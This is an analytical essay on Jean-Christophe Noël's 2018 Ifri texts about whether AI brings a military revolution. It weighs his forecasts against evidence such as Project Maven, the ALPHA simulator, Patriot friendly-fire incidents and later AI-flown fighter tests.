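# Jean-Christophe Noël on whether AI brings a military revolution

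## Who is Jean-Christophe Noël, and what does he mean by a military revolution?

Jean-Christophe Noël is a retired French Air Force colonel who writes on air power and military technology for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a think tank in Paris. In the last three months of 2018, he published three texts on how artificial intelligence will affect war. He expected AI that performs one narrow task at a time to extend a change that armed forces had begun in the 1990s. He thought AI combined with automated weapons might bring a "military revolution", historians' term for changes in warfare deep enough to reshape states. He left open the possibility that a machine with the full range of human abilities would completely change the relation between people and war.

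### A pilot turned analyst

Noël began his career as a fighter pilot. He then held staff posts, working mainly on doctrine (the principles by which a force expects to fight) and foresight, according to Ifri's profile of him, *Jean-Christophe Noël*. From 2006 to 2009 he was deputy head of the office of the air force's chief of staff, and in 2009 he was a military fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. From 2012 to 2017 he handled politico-military affairs at the French foreign ministry's policy planning centre. He retired from the air force in 2017, and by October 2018 he was an associate research fellow at Ifri.

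Noël's career shows in his writing. He draws his model of how people decide in war, and much of his evidence, from air combat. The evidence includes simulated dogfights, missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft, and software that monitors tired pilots. He takes seriously the fear that robots would deprive soldiers of what they think makes their profession honourable. He is not a computer scientist, and he relies on computer scientists to explain how machine learning works.

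Noël's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), the longest of the three texts, is a study that Ifri published on 16 October as number 84 in its Focus stratégique series. It has 78 pages and some 150 footnotes, and covers nearly everything he had to say, from the Pentagon's misuse of statistics in Vietnam to China's prospects and the idea of robots in whom soldiers might confide. Nathalie Guibert analysed it in *Le Monde*. Noël's *Comment l'intelligence artificielle va transformer la guerre* (2018), a six-page editorial without footnotes, followed on 5 November. It reduces the argument to the contrast between weak and strong AI, and sorts automated weapons into three models, the most automated of which he named "Terminator", according to how much room they leave for humans.

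The last text is Noël's article *L'Intelligence artificielle révolutionnera-t-elle l'art de la guerre ?*, which went online on 4 December 2018 in the winter issue of *Politique étrangère*, an Ifri journal. At twelve pages it is far shorter than the study, and some passages are almost word for word the same. The study is the better source for Noël's evidence, but it never defines the "new military revolution" in its subtitle. In it, Noël instead judged change by whether a technology alters only the forms of war or also its nature, a distinction he took from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. The article is the better source for his vocabulary because it ranks revolutions by level and defines each level.

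The tone also shifts a little between the study and the article, which appeared seven weeks apart. Early in the study, Noël cites the philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who suspects that some companies talk about human extinction to avoid more pressing debates. Noël ends the article by asking for barriers against extinction like those that nuclear strategists built.

His later work for Ifri covers related subjects: anti-aircraft threats to French forces (December 2018), digital power (2019), Israel's cyber sector (2020) and air superiority (January 2025).

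### Weak AI, strong AI and the decision loop

Noël considered several definitions of AI in the study before giving his own. Yann LeCun, then a research director at Facebook, had described the aim as getting machines to do what people generally credit to animals and humans. Noël liked this simple description but worried that it made AI and people look interchangeable, at a time when many already saw AI as a rival. Cédric Villani, the mathematician who wrote the French government's AI report that year, called AI a quest to understand human cognition and reproduce it. Noël took from Villani the advice to distinguish what exists from what may exist one day. He defined AI as a set of techniques for arranging matter so that it performs cognitive tasks effectively, by methods that need not derive from human experience. That last condition matters later because Noël expects machines to find moves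 that no officer would have considered.

Noël defines weak AI as AI that "can solve specific and limited problems". It already existed in 2018, and he credited its rise to faster processors, better algorithms and, above all, the growing mass of data available to train machines. One of his civilian examples is a program that picked out 95 per cent of the melanomas in a set of medical photographs, where doctors found 87 per cent. Another is Libratus, which beat excellent poker players in a contest of 120,000 hands. Neither could have done the other's task. "Weak" refers to this narrow scope, not to how well a system performs. The term also covers later systems, and Noël's forecasts of what weak AI will do in war assume systems that are more capable than those he knew and connected to one another.

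Strong AI, at that stage only a promise, would be able to perform all the tasks that humans perform, and a superintelligence would outdo humans at them. Elsewhere Noël emphasises autonomy. His editorial describes strong AI as able to understand complex problems and then solve them entirely by itself, and the English abstract of his study calls it "truly autonomous". But breadth and autonomy are different properties. A system might manage almost anything a person can do and still act only on orders, while an air-defence battery can fire on its own and be useless for anything else. Noël states the definition by breadth most carefully, and it is the safer one to hold him to.

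Noël also draws on John Boyd, an American airman, for his account of what decision-makers do. Boyd divided a fighter pilot's decision into four steps, known as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. As Noël describes it, the pilot watches the enemy aircraft, turns towards the best available position, makes the final decision and fires. Boyd then extended the scheme to any organisation with a task to carry out. Noël describes orientation as a movement in space, but Boyd mostly meant the mental work of making sense of what one has seen, which is the meaning that fits a headquarters. The side that completes the loop faster can react to events sooner and get inside its enemy's decision cycle, so that the enemy ends up responding to a situation that has already changed.

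Noël divides the OODA loop in two. AI that processes information speeds up the first two steps, observing and orienting. Machines take over the last two, deciding and acting, only when computers also send instructions to automated weapons. He made this division in the study, before he set out his scale of revolutions, but it almost exactly matches the line he later drew between a smaller revolution and a larger one.

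### Three sizes of change

The smaller one is the revolution in military affairs, or RMA. Noël defines it as a change in tactics in which armed forces respond to a new technology with original concepts, new organisations and new equipment. The standard example is the 1991 war in which the United States and its allies rapidly defeated Iraq. Many experts then asked how far information technology explained the victory, including the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich in his 1994 essay "Cavalry to Computer". In the model that took hold, sensors cover the battlefield and their data is merged, so the commander sees the enemy's whole layout at once and can manoeuvre or order fire accordingly. Admiral William Owens, then the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces, hoped for perfect knowledge of friendly and enemy operations inside a square 350 kilometres on a side.

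A comparison in the study shows most clearly how tactics changed. In Vietnam, American troops had to make a large effort to find the enemy and pin him down before they could destroy him, and reconnaissance and combat were separate jobs. With the sensors and guided weapons of the 1990s, Noël writes, detection alone could be fatal, because the shot might follow at once. He does not link these tactical changes to any change in politics or society.

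Noël defines a military revolution as a qualitative upheaval in the structure of armies and their way of fighting that leads to political and social change. He takes the idea from historians of early modern Europe. Michael Roberts dated his military revolution from 1560 to 1660, and Geoffrey Parker extended the period to 1500–1800, so a "revolution" in this sense need not be quick. In Noël's summary, artillery appeared on the battlefield and infantry gained new importance. In the seventeenth century, specialised institutions grew up to produce cannon and supply soldiers on campaign. Only states could afford this, and they emerged stronger.

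This was a military revolution because only states could afford the new way of fighting. If the guns had changed only how armies fought, it would have been an RMA. Evidence that AI has brought a military revolution would therefore have to come from outside the armed forces, from what happens to states and their citizens, rather than from counts of targets hit or hours saved.

Writers use these terms less consistently than Noël's definitions suggest. Krepinevich used "military revolutions" in the subtitle of the essay that Noël cites on the 1990s, and Noël lists Parker's book *The Military Revolution* in his footnote on RMAs. A reader who has only the study, without a definition of a military revolution, can easily take "revolution" in the large sense when Noël means the small one.

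Noël expects AI to trigger the political half of the change once it is combined with automation and spread widely through the armed forces. The first effect would be fewer warriors. Noël doubts some experts' conclusion that war would then be less expensive and less politically risky for the side with the better machines. An enemy who loses on the battlefield can move the war elsewhere, by attacking the other side's nationals or economic interests, or by provoking it into breaking international law.

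Noël gives more weight to the effect on citizens. Machiavelli blamed the ruin of the Italian city-states in the sixteenth century partly on the *condottieri*, hired captains who in his view fought a parody of war and dulled the military spirit of the people they served. Noël suggests that a public that entrusted part of its security to algorithms might lose its military spirit too. It would stop thinking about war and leave the defence institutions largely to themselves, and it would struggle to face the reality of war again if the robots failed.

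This is a serious argument, but it differs from the one about cannon. In the seventeenth century weapons changed politics through money, while in Noël's version of the AI case they do so through the attention of citizens. He does not ask in the article who could afford the automated armies he describes, or whether the answer would still be "only states", although his historical example raises that question.

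Noël admits how little anyone can foresee. He compares the observer of AI in 2018 to a sixteenth-century witness asked what gunpowder will do to war. With some imagination and a knowledge of Leonardo da Vinci's inventions, this witness might have guessed at personal firearms, ever larger cannon, and even a destructive power great enough to threaten the human species. The list includes only weapons and leaves out the arms works and supply services that, by Noël's definition, made gunpowder a military revolution. If the comparison holds, the political consequences of AI will be harder to predict than the machines.

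Noël ranks what he calls a mutation above the military revolution, taking the word from the historian Laurent Henninger. A mutation is a change in the relation between humans and war on the scale of a change of civilisation, and he thinks that strong AI would certainly cause one. The writers he relies on disagree about the few precedents. The futurologist Alvin Toffler counted three: the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions. Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy at King's College London, counts two. He says the first came about a hundred thousand years ago, when cognitive changes set humans on the way to conquering the world and war acquired the foundations it has had since, and that AI will bring the second.

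Toffler counted changes in how societies live and produce, while Payne counted changes in how minds work. Noël needs Payne's criterion because computers had already brought the latest mutation by Toffler's count, and Noël's case for strong AI rests on expecting it to reason differently from people. He is also stricter than Payne, who ties the coming mutation to the development of AI in general.

Noël uses these definitions to set out four stages. The first covers applications that existed in 2018, such as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds objects in drone footage, and is not a revolution of any kind. The second is a new RMA, which could follow in the short and medium term as weak AI improves. The third is a military revolution, which would take longer and need AI and automation together. The fourth is strong AI and the mutation it would set off, which Noël says will "perhaps"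 come in the distant future.

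## Does task-specific AI revolutionise war, or speed up changes already under way?

Noël concludes that weak AI will probably not revolutionise war, but will amplify strategic choices that armed forces have already made. In the later article he was slightly bolder and wrote that weak AI could help to set off a new revolution in military affairs (RMA), one that would extend the RMA of the 1990s. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine quotes the analysts Michael Vickers and Robert Martinage, who describe RMAs as "periods of discontinuous change" that make existing means of war obsolete or secondary. The change Noël expects from weak AI falls short of that, because he expects armed forces to do faster, and with more information, what they have been trying to do since the 1990s.

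### An enabler, and an American habit

In April 2018 a Pentagon official counted 592 defence projects that used some form of AI. Many of the applications Noël describes are modest, such as software that translates for soldiers abroad, predicts when an engine part will fail, or will one day monitor the 3,400 local networks aboard the aircraft carrier USS Truman. He concludes, following the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, that AI is an enabler rather than a weapon, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to the fighter aircraft or the tank. On this view, no single AI-driven machine will dominate the battlefield, and the gains will come from doing many existing tasks better.

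The comparison of AI with electricity and the combustion engine supports a modest forecast less well than it seems to. Without the combustion engine there would have been no tanks or fighter aircraft. Noël notes that electricity and the engine, once mature, set off an industrial revolution that led armed forces to reorganise. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to where AI's effects will appear, but a poor one to their size.

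His stronger evidence for continuity comes from American history. Since the 1950s, Noël argues, American leaders have three times felt militarily inferior, or at least uneasy about the balance of forces, and each time they have looked for a technology to make up the difference. In the 1950s Soviet forces in Europe had a large advantage in numbers. The Eisenhower administration, which did not want to raise military spending, deployed tactical nuclear weapons so that Soviet units could not safely mass for a breakthrough. After Vietnam the Pentagon invested in computers, networks and precision munitions. Noël ties this second "offset strategy" to the RMA. It succeeded against Iraq in 1991, and for two decades Russia and China could not compete. Then both adopted the same technologies and could hinder American forces from reaching a war zone. In the mid-2010s the deputy defence secretary, Robert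 Work, responded by championing the Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to use AI and autonomy to restore a lead so large that nobody would risk a conventional war.

The Pentagon has been consistent in what it wants throughout this history. It is unclear whether AI will deliver it, and rivals eventually copied the second offset.

The third offset does go further than the second in how much commanders could know about the enemy. In the 1990s the aim was to know where everything on the battlefield was at that moment. Noël expects AI to also take in the enemy's doctrine and procedures, how his generals reason, psychological and sociological factors, and the state of his economy. It would compare current data with older data to show commanders how things were changing. In Noël's slogans, the "search and destroy" of Vietnam became "see it, shoot it", and with AI it may become "find it, manage it",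 because a force that knows its enemy well can choose to watch him instead of destroying him. His most ambitious example is COMPASS, a Pentagon programme that uses game theory, modelling and existing data to try to infer an adversary's intentions in a conflict short of conventional war.

In terms of Boyd's loop, all this helps with observing and orienting. A staff that finishes those steps sooner can seize the initiative, time its attacks and send just enough units to the right place. Noël imagines a new blitzkrieg against an enemy too overwhelmed to react. But observing is easier to automate than orienting. Finding a lorry in a video has a right answer, and there are millions of pictures of lorries to train on. Orienting includes working out what enemy generals secretly intend, and there is no comparable collection of past intentions to train on.

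### From the body count to Maven

The Pentagon had tried to understand a war through data before, in Vietnam, and it went badly. Robert McNamara, who had applied statistics to management at Ford, became defence secretary and put Alain Enthoven in charge of bringing the same methods to the Pentagon. Noël retells a famous story that sounds like a joke. In 1969, someone feeds a computer everything known about Vietnam and the United States, from population to army size, and asks when America will win. The computer replies that it won in 1964. In practice, soldiers took needless risks to compile the body count, the tally of enemy dead, and some died doing it. Staffs passed up falsified figures to please their superiors. Analysts ignored or could not measure better signs, such as whether villagers smiled at passing soldiers.

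Noël cites Enthoven's view that there had been too little analysis, not too much, and does not conclude that counting was a mistake. Enthoven himself distrusted the body count because captured documents had shown how inaccurate American estimates were. But he thought rough figures could still have revealed patterns if someone had made the effort to interpret them.

That defence is unsurprising from the man who ran the analysis, and it addresses only half the problem. Better analysis, by people or by AI, might have made sense of imprecise numbers, but it would have had more trouble with numbers that people had invented to satisfy the analysts. An AI trained on falsified reports learns the falsehoods in them, and Noël's preference for fewer and better-chosen indicators would not prevent this.

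By 2011 the difficulty was the volume of video. US Air Force drones recorded 325,000 hours that year, which Noël notes would take a single analyst 37 years to watch. That figure assumes watching around the clock; at 2,000 working hours a year, it would take more than 160 years. In the article, Noël adds that operators reportedly processed only 15 per cent of the intelligence they had. Project Maven, which Work launched in 2017, addressed the backlog with software that alerts operators when a person or vehicle of interest appears. By the end of that year American forces were using it against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and it reportedly recognised the people, vehicles or buildings they were looking for in 80 per cent of cases.

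Maven is Noël's best evidence for amplification, because in this first form it did an existing job faster without changing it. But the 80 per cent figure implies that the software missed one object in five, and Noël gives no rate of false alarms. Finding four out of five objects is a large gain when nobody would otherwise have watched the footage, but the same rate would be alarming as a basis for deciding what to bomb. That matters more now that Maven has become a targeting system, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

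### ALPHA, and the man it beat

Noël's most dramatic evidence comes from a flight simulator. In October 2015 a program called ALPHA fought Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, and shot him down every time, while Lee never scored a kill. According to *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), a University of Cincinnati press release that Noël quotes at length, ALPHA went on to beat other experts, even when its aircraft had handicaps in speed, turning, missiles and sensors. Noël rightly says in both texts that nobody had yet shown this superiority outside a simulator, but there are also problems with the simulation itself.

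Gene Lee, ALPHA's opponent, had also helped develop it. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016), which presented ALPHA, lists him as the last of its six authors. He had also worked with Psibernetix, the company that built ALPHA, on tactics that would exploit its numbers and its opponent's mistakes. His much-quoted praise of ALPHA as the most "credible AI" he had seen is therefore praise of his own project. Noël describes him as a veteran fighter pilot, but the paper calls him a former air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from the ground or from a radar aircraft, though he had taught adversary tactics and flown in several fighters.

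In the mission that Ernest and Cohen analyse, ALPHA flew four aircraft against two, but had shorter-range missiles and no radar aircraft in support, so it is hard to say which side had the advantage. People who flew against ALPHA at the company used a simple interface that gave them "a modest, but reasonable, amount of control" over their two aircraft. It is unclear whether Lee used the same interface. The paper leaves formal results to later publications.

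Noël writes that ALPHA could examine its options and respond 250 times faster than its human opponents, but Reilly was comparing ALPHA's speed with how fast those opponents could blink. According to the paper, ALPHA took 6.5 milliseconds to complete a cycle (under one millisecond without handling incoming data), while a person needs 150 to 300 milliseconds just to react to something seen. Over a complete cycle, ALPHA is therefore roughly 23 to 46 times faster than a human reflex. The gap with human planning must be wider, but the paper does not measure it.

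Lee easily beat the Air Force's previous program but could not beat ALPHA, although he knew its tactics. This shows that ALPHA was a real advance on earlier software, but it is weak evidence that machines outfight pilots. ALPHA also fits poorly into Noël's own scheme. It steered the aircraft and fired the missiles, so it was both deciding and acting, the two steps he reserves for AI joined to automation.

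AI has since flown real fighter jets. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that an AI-controlled F-16 carried the secretary of the Air Force in pursuit of a crewed jet. A year later, the Swedish manufacturer Saab (2025) announced that an AI agent called Centaur had flown its Gripen E fighter through combat exercises beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. By the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen with a pilot aboard, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Saab has now also flown its own agents after training them for millions of simulated hours, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*.

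The most useful check on ALPHA is a set of American flights in April 2026, in which a modified F-16, the X-62A, made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 training jet. The AI steered by live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). On 26 October 2026, two uncrewed FQ-44As also flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres under AI software at a test range in Nevada (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*). They used tactics for combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Another uncrewed type, the YFQ-42, has fired live missiles in a test (Greenbaum, 2026, *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles*).

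So AI can fly a real fighter against a real target, but it is still unclear whether it can beat good pilots. Neither Ryan nor Halldale gives a score, and intercepting a training jet is different from a dogfight. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit. The programme's manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of a real war, and whether pilots could trust it.

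### Four forecasts

Noël's boldest forecast about weak AI is that it will favour attack. Drawing on Kenneth Payne, he thinks AI could overturn Clausewitz's view that defence is the stronger form of war, because a defender depends on delay, fortification, dispersal and camouflage, and AI would weaken all of them. The study says that AI will favour attack "without any doubt", while the article says only that it could.

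In Ukraine, by contrast, defence has the advantage, according to the military historian Hew Strachan (2026). He writes in *War and Technology* that the mix of crewed aircraft, uncrewed systems and precision missiles has become the main cause of stalemate there. One reason is that attackers have to leave cover, and small drones that an operator steers through an on-board camera work best against troops in the open, according to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution*. Advantages also don't last. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* describes how advances in drones and electronic warfare repeatedly counter each other.

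This is strong evidence against the forecast but does not quite refute it. People still steer many of these drones, and Noël was describing a side with a constant lead in information, which neither army has. Strachan reports that NATO blames the stalemate on both armies' inability to combine air and ground forces, which is close to Stephen Biddle's view that training matters more than technology. Strachan points out that Israel, which prides itself on short wars, has also ended up in a war of attrition. Ukraine has mounted an assault with robots alone, so machines can attack. But Noël offers no case in which AI helped an attacker more than a defender, and the war in Ukraine has not provided a convincing one.

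Noël is more convincing when he expects AI to work best at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Algorithms do well with a limited number of objects that follow fixed rules. Warships and aircraft are few and constrained by physics, whereas on land there are people everywhere, which makes prediction harder. Noël expects victories in single duels to add up to control of the sea and air, after which the winner can act on land. The flights since 2024 are consistent with his expectation about the air. Cyberspace fits his reasoning badly, because it contains many objects and people keep rewriting its rules.

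Even in air combat, where physics limits how an enemy aircraft can move, its pilot may try something unexpected. Ernest and Cohen warned that human opponents might fly strangely, even suicidally, to confuse a program that had not been trained on such behaviour. On land, drones have come to define the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS, though humans largely control them.

Noël also expects large land formations to suffer, because units that follow a detailed doctrine are predictable. An AI given an army's doctrine could infer its intentions, much as Jomini, who knew Napoleon personally, was able to suggest to the allies in 1814 the plan that would defeat him. It could also identify the supply hubs on which large units depend. Noël thinks the armies of authoritarian states would be especially exposed, because their regimes limit their freedom of action.

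Noël was right that massing forces has become dangerous, but there is little sign so far that the cause is the one he gave, AI that predicts an enemy's behaviour. Strachan describes drones and missiles that find headquarters by their electronic signals and noise, which give a headquarters away whatever doctrine it follows. Noël's argument also applies to machines, because an enemy can learn the patterns in software that behaves predictably.

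Noël also considers how AI could be used to target individuals. He takes the term "hyperpersonalisation" of war from Charles Dunlap, an American general who wrote in 2014 about big data as a weapon. Noël's example is Cambridge Analytica, which exploited the personal data of 87 million Facebook users for tailored election propaganda. An army might send messages that push particular soldiers to reveal their position or desert. It might also profile promising foreign officers for years, in case one of them later commands the enemy.

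The evidence from recent wars concerns killing more than persuasion. Strachan writes that Israel's forces have used AI intelligence "to real effect" against Hamas, though he does not say how far it singled out particular people. He adds a point Noël missed, that better intelligence and precision seem to encourage the use of firepower, perhaps because they supply more legitimate targets. He cites the Israeli military's own figure of 70,000 direct deaths in Gaza, most of them civilians, so knowing more about individuals has not limited the violence to those individuals.

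### Strachan's case for evolution

Strachan's article, published in the same journal as Noël's, draws on history to answer nearly the same question. New weapons rarely perform as well as their champions promise. Drone operators cannot see through mist or rain, and many drones carry such small charges that artillery shells are in some respects better. No army starts from nothing, so every army has to mix new equipment with old. The enemy copies the technology, counters it or goes underground. Strachan therefore concludes that technology's effect on war has been more evolutionary than revolutionary.

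Noël would accept most of this. He also insists that the enemy influences the outcome, and his argument that AI is an enabler implies that its effect depends on the tasks it is used for and the organisations that use it. They disagree about speed. Noël expects the side with the best AI to set the pace, while Strachan expects that side's opponent to adapt.

Strachan accepts that three things could break the pattern: the use of nuclear weapons, software that joins up forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and artificial general intelligence, which is roughly Noël's strong AI. The software, the most relevant of the three here, would bring fire from many places onto a target within minutes or seconds, without massing troops. Strachan notes that the idea goes back to the 1990s, and it is very close to what Noël means by weak AI extending the RMA. Noël calls this amplification, while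 Strachan, though a sceptic, goes further and calls it potentially revolutionary.

His evidence, however, consists mostly of goals. The head of the British army declared in 2024 that he would double its lethality without adding soldiers, a government review the next year mentioned tripling it, and the US Army aimed in an exercise to take out 1,500 targets a day. All three measure success by destruction, as the body count did.

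Strachan is less reliable on AI itself. He writes that it is currently no better than the human inputs it harvests from the internet, but machines can learn more than what people have already written down. Saab's agents learned from simulated flights, and ALPHA trained against versions of itself. Strachan is right, though, to warn that inaccurate or biased information could mislead commanders into disaster, and Vietnam supports his warning.

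Strachan's remark that software is cheaper and politically easier than reintroducing conscription may be his most valuable contribution to Noël's question. A government that buys integrated systems can put off asking its citizens to serve. Noël feared that people who entrusted their security to algorithms would stop thinking about war, but he thought this danger would come only after automation had spread through the armed forces. Strachan describes a version of it that needs only better software. He also sees civilian contractors moving closer to the front line and into the chain of command, and expects new tensions between soldiers and politicians. If he is right, the political changes that Noël considers necessary for a military revolution could begin while AI is still weak.

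## Who should decide when machines act faster than people?

As long as AI only helps with observing and orienting, officers can take the time they need to decide. Once software also sends orders to weapons, people become the slowest part of the system. Noël argues that armed forces have always fought at the speed of human thought, because officers need a minimum of time to analyse a situation and decide, and subordinates have to understand an order before carrying it out. Computers that followed the battle and directed automated weapons could skip most of this, without tiring. A force that waited for a person to decide would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

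The US Navy has faced a small version of this problem since the 1980s, when it introduced Aegis to defend its fleet against aircraft and missiles. Noël describes four modes. In semi-automatic mode, people use the system's information to decide when to fire and at what. In "automatic special" mode, they set priorities in advance, such as missiles first, then bombers, then fighters, and Aegis acts on them by itself. In automatic mode, it works alone while keeping commanders informed. In "casualty" mode, it does whatever seems most likely to save the ship. Hypersonic missiles, which leave defenders even less time, strengthen the case for the more automatic modes.

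In 2017, John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, defined "hyperwar" as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, according to the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*. In a 2021 article for NDU Press, Husain described the result as "minimizing human control over most decisions".

Aegis offers only limited support for the case for hyperwar. It protects ships from attacks, such as missile strikes, in which the attacker determines how much time the crew has to respond. Allen and Husain extend this reasoning to war in general, where many decisions have no such deadline. Noël warns that speed can be the wrong basis for a strategy against insurgents, because the societies they live in change far more slowly than computers work.

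### The case for keeping people in charge

Noël calls the opponents of this kind of war military humanists. They have no manifesto and object for different reasons, but they agree that war is too serious to leave to algorithms. They accept machines that help people, as long as people stay in control.

One objection is that the software is unreliable. In one experiment, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a tiny change to the pixels, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Enemies can exploit such weaknesses, and they can also change the problem after the software has learned it. By 2007 Iraqi insurgents had devised more than 90 ways of setting off roadside bombs. When the US Army sent robots to destroy the bombs, insurgents built small walls of cement or rubbish around the bombs to obstruct the robots.

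Commanders could also lose control of software even when it works properly. Retracing how an AI reached its conclusion takes time, which a commander under attack does not have. Noël thinks this would be a particular problem in a coalition, where allies might contest an unwelcome order if nobody could quickly explain the reasons for it.

Ethical objections to military AI usually concern machines that kill by themselves, but Noël's most interesting example involves no autonomous weapon. An AI might advise a commander to use one unit as a diversion and another for the main assault, based on scattered information such as the soldiers' physical condition. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover this case because an officer would still give the order, even though the algorithm had determined who ran the greater risk.

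Finally, robots in the front line would threaten soldiers' sense of their profession, which rests on their willingness to kill and to risk death. Yet Noël's own evidence suggests that soldiers may get used to robots quickly. American troops named them after celebrities and pets, and some gave their medals to machines that had saved their lives. In a 2011 survey of 746 men and women on operations, 80 per cent said they liked or appreciated working with robots. But those robots had taken over tasks that few soldiers would miss, and soldiers might be less willing to accept a robot that led an assault.

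### Two friendly aircraft

Noël's main evidence for loss of control is the Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He relies partly on *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the system on and off for more than 35 years.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates in the lower atmosphere, which is full of friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but grew confident in it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

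In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes how several failures combined:

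- The computer's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a loss of power.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

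The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Noël says that the machine gave the order to fire and no operator intervened. The Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile, and US Central Command also concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The difference matters because a rule requiring human approval might have saved the Tornado if the machine had fired alone. But people did make the decision, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

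In the second case, commanders were trying to prevent another accident. They wanted a second look before anything fired, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

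Noël blames the operators for misunderstanding the order. In Hawley's version, the director either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. In both accounts, people were trying to keep control, and their safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

Hawley concludes that people are very poor at supervising automated systems. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system", even if someone is sitting at the controls. Yet he does not oppose automation, because operators who trusted the system too little could also be dangerous. In a large salvo of ballistic missiles, they would not let it react in time.

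### Wingman, flock and "Terminator"

The three models in Noël's editorial divide authority as follows.

| Model | What the human decides | What the machines decide |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal wingman | Every initiative the robot takes | How to carry out each order |
| Flocking | Each robot's task, and whether it may fire without asking | How to do the task, and when to fire if the leader has delegated this |
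| "Terminator" | The task | The plan and its execution |

The wingman and the flock come from *Loyal Wingman, Flocking, and Swarming*, a 2018 article by US Air Force officers Wassmuth and Blair. In their account, a pilot gives specific orders to a wingman and more general ones to a flock of roughly six to 24 aircraft. In a swarm of more than a hundred, the pilot cannot follow individual machines and has to command the whole group through algorithms.

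Noël gives the machines more authority than Wassmuth and Blair do. In their example of flocking, a helicopter pilot leads a dozen armed drones, and a drone that finds an anti-aircraft gun requests permission before shooting the gun's crew. Noël's leader, whom he calls a shepherd, can give that permission in advance. Wassmuth and Blair also keep a human in charge of a swarm's direction of attack, while Noël uses swarms as an example of full automation. But the number of robots does not determine how much they decide, since a single Patriot battery can fire automatically and a thousand drones could wait for one person's order.

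The wingman is the model closest to entering service. The US Air Force intends to fly the FQ-44A and YFQ-42, uncrewed jets it tested in 2026, alongside crewed fighters, though the FQ-44A's test flights suggest that it needs less direction than Noël's wingman. Noël writes that something else could replace the wingman within a generation or two. Wassmuth and Blair expect all the models to coexist, which seems more likely because small drones cannot keep up with fighters, and expensive jets are too few to overwhelm an enemy by numbers.

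### Is the middle a good place to stop?

Noël prefers flocking because it might satisfy both sides: machines would deal with what people can anticipate, leaving the shepherd free to handle surprises. In support, he cites David Mindell, a professor of aeronautics, who thinks 5 best describes the design of the aerospace projects he studied, on a scale from 0 (a system designed entirely around a person) to 10 (complete automation). The Apollo spacecraft could have landed on the Moon automatically, but the engineers, under pressure, added controls that let the crew take over. NASA also controlled its Mars rovers from Earth despite a signal delay of about 20 minutes, accepting that a rover would need four years to do what a geologist could do in a week.

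These examples show that full automation is not inevitable, but they are a weak guide to war. The Apollo controls were a concession to pressure, so their existence does not prove that they made the landing safer. The rovers could remain under human control because, as Noël himself says, the mission's success did not depend on time. In war, the problem comes from the enemy's speed, and neither project had an enemy.

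His other example comes from freestyle chess, in which players may use computers. In 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament, beating grandmasters and supercomputers. According to Noël, they studied each opponent's personality and style, then chose from the computers' suggestions the move that opponent would find hardest, instead of looking for the best possible move. Chess players call a human and computer playing together a centaur. *Human Machine Teaming and the Future of Air Operations* (Briant, 2021), a later Ifri study, applies the same idea to air forces.

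The win is now 21 years old and is weaker evidence today, because chess engines have become so much stronger than any grandmaster that a person who overrules one will usually make the move worse. Noël's study describes a game in which the program AlphaZero gave up a bishop against another program, and very strong players saw the point only later. A centaur's human player might have rejected that sacrifice.

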